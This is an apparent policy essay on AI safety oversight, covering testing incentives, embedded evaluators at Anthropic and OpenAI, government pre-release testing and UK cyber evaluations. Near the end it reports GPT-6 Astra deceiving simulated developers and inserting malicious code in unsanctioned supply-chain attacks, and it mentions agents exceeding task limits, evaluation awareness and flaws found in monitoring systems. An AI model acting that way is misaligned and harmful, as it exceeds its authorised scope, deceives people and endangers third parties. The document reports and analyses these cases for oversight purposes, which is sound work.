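An invented game with two companies shows why good intentions may not be enough. Each company decides whether to test its models thoroughly before release. Testing takes money and time, so a company that skips it can take customers from one that tests. The numbers are profits, with company A's first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| **A skips** | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

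If B tests, A earns 8 by testing and 9 by skipping. If B skips, A earns 5 by testing and 6 by skipping. So A gains 1 by skipping, whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both skip and earn 6 each, although each would earn 8 if both tested.

A company in this position could sincerely want a law that requires testing and still be reluctant to test alone, so asking for the law is not hypocritical in itself. If neither company is testing and A starts, A loses 1 and B gains 3. If a law makes both test, each gains 2. Testing first is more impressive than asking for a law because the company loses by it, which is also why few companies can be expected to keep testing without help.

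That help could come from customers or from the law. Suppose customers who trust a company that tests add *r* to its profit, and the law imposes an average fine of *f* on a company that skips. Testing now beats skipping against a rival that tests if 8 + *r* is greater than 9 − *f*. Against a rival that skips, 5 + *r* must be greater than 6 − *f*. Both conditions reduce to the same one:

*r* + *f* > 1

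Trust and law can therefore substitute for each other. If customers don't reward testing, the fine has to exceed 1. If the reward is 0.4, a fine above 0.6 is enough. If the reward is 1.2, both companies will test without a law. A developer with many safety-conscious customers, such as banks and hospitals, needs less legal pressure than one whose users mostly want a cheap chatbot.

The fine in this formula is an average over all violations, including those nobody catches. If inspectors catch one violation in four, an average fine of 0.6 requires an actual fine of 2.4. A law with large penalties and few inspectors may therefore do less than it appears to.

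The two companies could also solve the problem themselves if they compete repeatedly and each can see whether the other has tested. Each could test as long as its rival did, and stop permanently once the rival skipped. A company that cheated would then gain an extra 1 now and lose 2 in every later round. That is enough to keep both testing if they value profit in the next round at more than a third of the same profit today. The arrangement is more likely to fail when there are many competitors, or when a company thinks one early release could win it the market.

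Customers' trust has another weakness as a substitute for law, because customers can reward only what they believe a company has done. Suppose testing costs 1 and earns a reward of 1.2, but a company that skips the tests can still earn 0.5 by publishing a reassuring report. Testing then earns only 0.7 more than skipping, which is less than it costs, so skipping is more profitable. An average fine above 0.3 for misleading reports would make honest testing the better choice. Independent checks could do the same without a fine if they made such reports hard enough to fake.

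## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to match the commitment. Unlike a system card's readers, these "embedded evaluators", as the industry calls them, can check the card against the records behind it.

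Amodei said that evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and OpenAI on 16 November. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's agreements give outsiders much less access than employees have.

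### What each company agreed to

Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to what its own risk assessment teams have, Reuters reported. They will assess Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

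OpenAI signed up four evaluators and gave each a narrower job, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. METR will test OpenAI's monitoring and look for misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they work, will help monitor and debug training.

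The table compares METR's agreement with Anthropic to OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce. Apollo's terms come from its announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Transluce's terms come from its own post, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
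|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Systems | Similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Code, training records and unfinished models, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with selected tests and transcripts |
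| Employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | People OpenAI approves |
| Publication | Its own findings, with no veto | Two reports with its own conclusions | Its own report, but no results on internal-only models |
| What the company can cut | Narrowly defined categories | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
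| What the evaluator can say about cuts | It can dispute them publicly without revealing the content | It can explain how they affect its conclusions | It can say whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

METR has less freedom at OpenAI than at Anthropic. At OpenAI, it can set its own priorities only within one training run and the agreed access. As Mother Jones pointed out, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work would be narrower than the alignment assessment METR had proposed in October.

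Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Altman had promised "employee-like access", so OpenAI had not kept that promise when it announced the programme. Mowshowitz is glad the agreements exist, since he thinks nobody forced OpenAI to make them, and he thinks they plausibly satisfy the White House Accord. But OpenAI mentioned the Accord and left out Altman's pledge, which looked to him like a retreat from the stronger commitment.

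OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio). That is a reasonable case for starting small, but Anthropic had given METR much more access a month earlier, also without standards to follow.

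Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with only METR in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less access but can publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tested Astra's safeguards, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had just disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against this kind of misuse, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is. Anthropic can therefore block an outside review of a risk where it recently admitted a mistake. OpenAI has no such power over the whole of Transluce's report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio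 more access and freedom to publish after the review.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments for a year before its staff began working inside the company. In the first assessment, a practice run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe.

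METR (2025) read drafts of that report with and without redactions. It then asked Anthropic for more evidence and received some in writing and some in conversation. Anthropic revised its report several times as a result, and METR revised its review. The evidence included capability tests, an audit of the models' alignment, observations of models in use, and experiments with models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

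METR could judge whether this evidence supported the conclusion. It was less able to check whether the evidence was complete and accurate, and it warned that its methods at the time would not work against a developer that tried to game the review. Employee-level access reduces this problem because an evaluator who can search the original records depends less on what the company chooses to send.

The next review, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, was mostly favourable. Anthropic revised the report while METR was working, so METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions and explained how they differed. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR said that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, though some parts would benefit from more analysis.

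In May, METR disagreed with Anthropic much more sharply. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The company concluded that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research of any kind. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to measure the model's limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, as METR (2026) explains in its updated review.

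METR (2026) did not think Anthropic had adequately supported this conclusion. It objected to the sample size, the survey's wording and the lack of detail in the questions. It also cited its own earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

A sample of 16 can establish little. Even if all 16 had said that the model could not do the job, and they were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, up to 17% of the researchers might still disagree, at 95% confidence. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it would not help if most researchers misjudge how much a model contributes to their work.

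METR's other objection was that Anthropic had asked about replacing researchers, when AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace a researcher. This objection would apply even if every answer were right. If a model doubled the speed of Anthropic's research while people still directed it, dangerous capabilities could arrive in half the time, even if no job had been automated.

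In its August risk report, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but, according to rud.is, with noticeably less conviction, because its best tests no longer gave useful measurements.

According to its list of publications, METR reviewed the August report's section on misalignment on 20 October and the section on automated research on 5 November. Later in November, NPR reported that a recent outside report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development had alarmed people in the field. NPR did not name the report, but the description fits METR's November review.

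Embedded evaluators have also found problems at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to test how well OpenAI monitors its AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system, as CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported on 22 October. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting the safeguards it relied on in practice, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

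A METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year and also found several new vulnerabilities. At both companies, one or two outsiders found weaknesses within a month that staff had missed. This is good evidence that embedding outside evaluators works even on a small scale, at least when the task is to break a particular system.

### Can the evaluators see enough?

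Apollo Research argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that testing a finished model from outside reveals less and less about whether it is deceptive, because of evaluation awareness (a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested). Apollo had only three days with Astra, but its new agreement gives it four months and lets it study how training shaped a model's behaviour.

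Apollo can examine only the claims, models and periods it has agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI may also withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It has promised not to withhold material merely because it looks bad. But Apollo may not be able to tell whether a refusal on security grounds is genuine, since it can't see what OpenAI is protecting.

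Transluce has found a partial answer to this. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A reader will trust a favourable finding less if OpenAI refused four out of five requests than if it granted all five. Transluce can report this without revealing OpenAI's secrets, and every embedded evaluator could do the same.

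METR asked for more in October, when it proposed that outside researchers evaluating unreleased models ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". It also wanted private interviews with staff.

Evaluators benefit from talking to employees, who know which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She said that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack messages, where much of its internal discussion takes place.

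Suppose an OpenAI engineer sees a model hide an error during training and wants to tell Apollo. Unless the engineer is on OpenAI's list of approved contacts, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can listen to an approved contact, but it can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

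The rule on confirmation has a sensible purpose, because an employee can be mistaken and a published rumour could do unfair damage. The rule on approved contacts is harder to defend, because an engineer with a complaint about the company must first tell the company about the conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, but this doesn't help an engineer who wants to stay anonymous.

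Anthropic's arrangement is better here, although encouraging staff to talk does not guarantee them privacy. Its main weakness is its small scale. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, in the same article, calls the agreement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for.

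Krell's objection matters more if METR is looking for rare problems than for common ones. Suppose six evaluators can read a random 5% of a company's internal incident records. If 60 of the company's records describe a serious problem, the chance that the evaluators find at least one is about 95%. If only 10 do, the chance falls to 40%, and if only one does, it is 5%. A small team can therefore find a common problem, but it will probably miss a rare one unless someone tells it where to look.

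Evaluators can review more records by having AI agents read them. METR and Redwood did this in investigating July's attack on Hugging Face, and they acknowledged that the agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. It would help if Anthropic let METR's team grow as its models became more capable, as Krell suggests.

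In the same investigation, METR and Redwood had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They noticed gaps in the data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, they would have based their findings on incomplete records. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

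Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, which Balesni had also worked on.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believed he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account and Wang's. In hers, she warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next.

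Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to another NPR story, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he invited the company to put any specific concerns to the three of them in writing.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for doing so. It declined to argue the case in public because it generally keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* carries the statement at length.

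Nobody outside the company can tell from these accounts who is right. A company may cite privacy to protect its employees or to avoid explaining itself. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz writes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he attributes this to OpenAI's track record rather than to evidence about the dismissals.

The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its own safety researchers and external ones. OpenAI said it agreed, and it signed METR the following month. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut METR off, but it had not done so by then.

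Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals make embedded evaluation harder, because engineers who don't know what Korbak did wrong will struggle to judge what they can safely tell METR. OpenAI could help without discussing the three cases by publishing a rule on what staff may share with an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows it. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed a public letter in September asking for protection from retaliation, along with broad access and independent control of findings.

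### Can they publish what they find?

Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to keep control that they had promised to give up. On 5 October, more than three weeks after the pledges, they were still seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators, according to one of Reuters' sources.

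Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

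OpenAI did not follow that practice in the summer's exercise on its monitoring system. METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had cut. Readers therefore cannot tell whether such a summary is short because the evaluators found little or because OpenAI removed a lot. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

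The new agreements improve on this, but they still let OpenAI remove evidence. Suppose Apollo concludes from a section of OpenAI's training code that training rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. OpenAI could have the code removed as confidential. Apollo could still publish its conclusion and explain that the redaction had weakened its case, but readers would have to trust Apollo's account of the code.

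More seriously, Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it can examine at least one of them. The attack on Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so this rule could hide the kind of finding that the public most needs. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them privately. OpenAI could reduce the harm by letting Transluce publish its results about a model once that model is released, or after a fixed period if it never is.

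METR's terms at Anthropic are much stronger. By giving up its veto, Anthropic has made itself vulnerable in O'Neill's sense, though only to one evaluator. METR says its report will openly describe the scope and limits of its work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

Narrow redactions can still matter. A person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that what a company considers valuable intellectual property is often relevant to a model's risk. Anthropic, for example, keeps model architecture off limits to METR. If a new architecture made a model's reasoning harder to monitor, METR might be able to measure the result but not examine the cause.

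A company can also influence a report without removing anything. METR and Redwood said they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was left out, and they stood by their findings. Still, most people read only the start of a long report, so a change of emphasis can alter what they learn. Evaluators could address this by publishing the company's comments beside the final text.

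METR's earlier work with several developers at once had a similar limit. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote each company a private report, and each company approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public version.

### Can they afford to lose access?

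An evaluator that depends on a company's money has a reason to avoid upsetting that company. METR says it takes no payment for assessing risk, though companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have let it access and use their models for free. In August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, so losing one developer would not bankrupt it.

Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide devices and a workspace. Both nonprofits are therefore less financially dependent on the company they evaluate than a typical auditor, which is paid by the company whose accounts it checks.

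Goodfire has closer commercial ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Its assessment is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns. To Mowshowitz this looks like contract work, which may make the models safer but which the public should not treat as an independent check. Anthropic's evaluator Faculty is also a business, owned by the consulting company Accenture, and would need strong publication rights to be convincing.

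METR has an older link to Anthropic. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which in 2022 received about $1.5 million in grants recommended by Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run that foundation at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. He later joined Anthropic and co-wrote the first risk report that METR reviewed. This does not show that anyone influenced METR, and its blunt review in May is some evidence that no one did. But an evaluator chosen by a public body would face fewer such doubts.

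Outside evaluators can replace a company's money more easily than the access it gives them. METR can evaluate publicly available models without any company's help, as it did with those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but it can't inspect a company's internal records uninvited. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence and a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves a trade-off, whether or not anyone says so.

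METR and Redwood have acknowledged that cost. They said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They may have been right, since an evaluator that offends every developer would have little access. But their caution would affect their findings about any company, even one that never threatened them, and readers can't measure by how much.

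An evaluator can speak more freely if it has access to several developers, because losing access to one would not end its work. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. However, one measure discussed in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but leave each evaluator more dependent on a single company. Companies could instead let an evaluator work at both but bar its individual staff from moving between them.

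The companies also choose their evaluators. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the evaluators examine. (Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, and OpenAI contests the suit.) The criticism also applies to Anthropic, because its managers picked METR and decided everyone else's tier.

Anthropic could give some of this power away now. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, is authorised to request an external review of the risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August report. An evaluator appointed by the Trust would not answer to the managers whose work it was checking. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which already hears evaluators' complaints about access and redactions, could also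 appoint an evaluator.

### The comparison with bank supervision

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. These inspectors get to know a bank's systems and staff, and can notice problems that would never appear in its published accounts. METR's team does similar daily work, so it should gain the same advantage over outsiders who see a model for three days.

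METR has much less power over Anthropic than US bank examiners have over banks. The law lets examiners inspect a bank's books without its managers' consent, and the bank cannot send them away after a critical report. Their agencies can order the bank to change its practices, fine it or remove its executives. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and although it can tell the public that a model is dangerous, it cannot delay the model's release.

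Legal powers don't guarantee effective supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it still hadn't fixed serious weaknesses that its supervisors had identified but not forced it to fix quickly. Krell also notes that bank supervisors have much larger teams and decades of established procedure, while METR has six people and is still developing its methods.

METR has one advantage over bank examiners, who generally have to keep their findings confidential. The reason for that secrecy is specific to banking, where a published warning could make depositors withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered. A critical report on an AI model might lose the developer customers, but it would not make the model more dangerous unless it revealed how to misuse it. Anthropic therefore has less reason than a bank to keep an examiner's conclusions from the public.

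METR can put pressure on Anthropic only through publicity, so its right to publish matters more than an examiner's would. No law requires Anthropic to keep METR, so that right depends on their agreement. Anthropic could make the right more secure by committing to a fixed term of several years and letting METR publish a final report if the company ended the arrangement early. If Anthropic then dismissed METR for being critical, the public would learn of both the dismissal and the criticism.

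## Government testing before release by agreement

Governments also test frontier models before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to provide it, much as METR depends on Anthropic's consent. The European Union has legal powers to evaluate models. AISI publishes some of its findings, but CAISI stopped publishing in 2026.

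### How a voluntary test works

CAISI belongs to NIST, the US government's standards agency. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes most of the process on the American side:

1. **Agreement.** The developer and the agency agree on what the agency may test. CAISI's agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research.
2. **Early access.** The developer gives the agency the model before the public can use it. Some of the models CAISI has tested were still unreleased when it announced its latest agreements.
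3. **Safeguards off.** Developers frequently supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.
4. **Tests.** CAISI's staff run the tests, and experts from other agencies may join them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.
5. **Report to the developer.** The agency tells the developer what it found. Any improvements that follow are voluntary.
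6. **Publication.** The agency may publish a report, the developer may mention the test in its system card, or the public may hear nothing.

Testing a model without its safeguards shows what someone might do with it after stealing it or breaking its protections, rather than what an ordinary customer would get.

Removing the safeguards also makes the test more dangerous. AISI published a report on an incident in which AI agents acted outside the limits of their task during one of its cyber evaluations. According to IT Brief UK, AISI is restricting internet access in such tests, adding monitoring that can stop an agent as it acts, and reviewing the tests' design so that containment doesn't depend on the model staying within its limits.

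### More than 40 American tests

MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations.

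NIST did not say how many of these tests it had published, or list the models. The published reports include joint work with the UK institute in late 2024 on two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone could already download those models, so CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission. Without a full list, outsiders can't work out what share of the tests became public, or whether CAISI held back the worst results.

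In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to a *Wall Street Journal* story based on unnamed sources. The pause was still in effect on 8 November, when Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the government had renamed the agency the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The agency had no permanent head after one director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

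Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry, while others think the connection could bring the center more money and influence. Nobody has produced an example of an altered finding, but the center could more easily show that its findings were intact if it still published them.

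### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June, the day OpenAI published its proposal for compulsory government tests. The order directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects sensitive government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

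Under Trump's AI executive order, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", early users whom the government helps to choose. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that an earlier draft set the period at 90 days. Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

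The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help a novice build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement. A developer that never asks for a ruling could also release a very capable model before the government tests it.

On 3 August the White House said that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that officials reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others a day later. Three sources told Axios that only companies in the process would receive the details (*White House plans to keep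 AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The government had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The order does not require the NSA to announce which models it has designated.

Keeping the benchmark's questions secret is reasonable, for the same reasons that developers keep some of theirs private. But the Cato Institute (2026) objects that the government is also hiding the list of participating companies and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Publishing these would not help an attacker. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics worry the companies the government has briefed may get a head start on the rest.

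The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models while the government keeps the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. This would add some time and cost, but it would provide a second opinion without exposing the benchmark.

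A company may also feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* predicts that taking part could become nearly compulsory, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny on national security grounds. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware, fears that officials could use the trusted-partner process against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic has particular reason to worry, because it is suing the Pentagon over its designation as a supply chain risk. If officials used secret criteria to treat the company unfairly, it would struggle to prove that they had done so.

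### The British tests of network attacks

AISI publishes reassuring results as well as alarming ones. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. It found no confirmed case of sabotage.

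In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI had planted a route into the network for a model to find. AISI then built harder simulations with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

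The hardest test network so far is "Zero Energy", which has stronger security and no planted attack route. According to AISI's abstract for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, the designers modelled likely threats and had the network's security reviewed, as a careful company might. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test.

| Model | Result on Zero Energy |
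|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every run it finished |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 attempts |

AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If the 12 attempts were independent, the model's true success rate on this network is at least 78%, with 95% confidence.

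Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. His advice included fixing flaws within hours instead of days, and taking systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them. Because AISI published the results instead of reporting them confidentially to OpenAI, companies can act on this advice, and a hospital can learn that its old servers are now at greater risk.

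### GPT-6 Astra's attacks outside its task

AISI also tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets without permission. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI asked the model to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. Other AI models simulated everything it interacted with, so no real system was at risk. AISI turned off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity, to see what the model would attempt without them.

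A supply chain attack reaches its target through software the target relies on. In some runs, Astra deceived simulated software developers and put malicious code into their projects, although nobody had asked it to. The table uses figures from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

| Model | Runs with a completed supply chain attack | Did it ask for permission? |
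|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | Never |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | Never |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% | Often |

When Astra asked for permission, it received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions can't fully explain the attacks.

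The percentages are consistent with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol in 48 runs each. If those were the counts and the runs were independent, Astra's true rate in these scenarios could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%, but chance alone would be unlikely to explain the gap between the models. A bigger uncertainty is whether Astra behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation, which AISI calls the test's main limitation. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI concluded that Astra could possibly attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation.

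OpenAI had drawn a more favourable conclusion about the same kind of behaviour. It describes Astra in its system card as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and says in its launch-day overview that Astra is less likely "overall" to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI's decoy test supports this, since only GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target. But in AISI's test, Astra attacked forbidden targets more than four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

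Both results can be right, because a model may respect one kind of boundary and ignore another, and an average can hide the difference. The security company Socket points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that, in OpenAI's replay of its staff's coding tasks, Astra received fewer serious flags in total than GPT-5.6 Sol but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and secret keys. OpenAI should therefore have said where Astra did worse whenever it claimed overall improvement. It reported AISI's finding in the full card but not in the overview.

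AISI published its own account 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so customers could not use the finding to decide whether to adopt the model at launch. OpenAI and AISI could solve this by agreeing to publish on the same day.

### Confidential tests and public results

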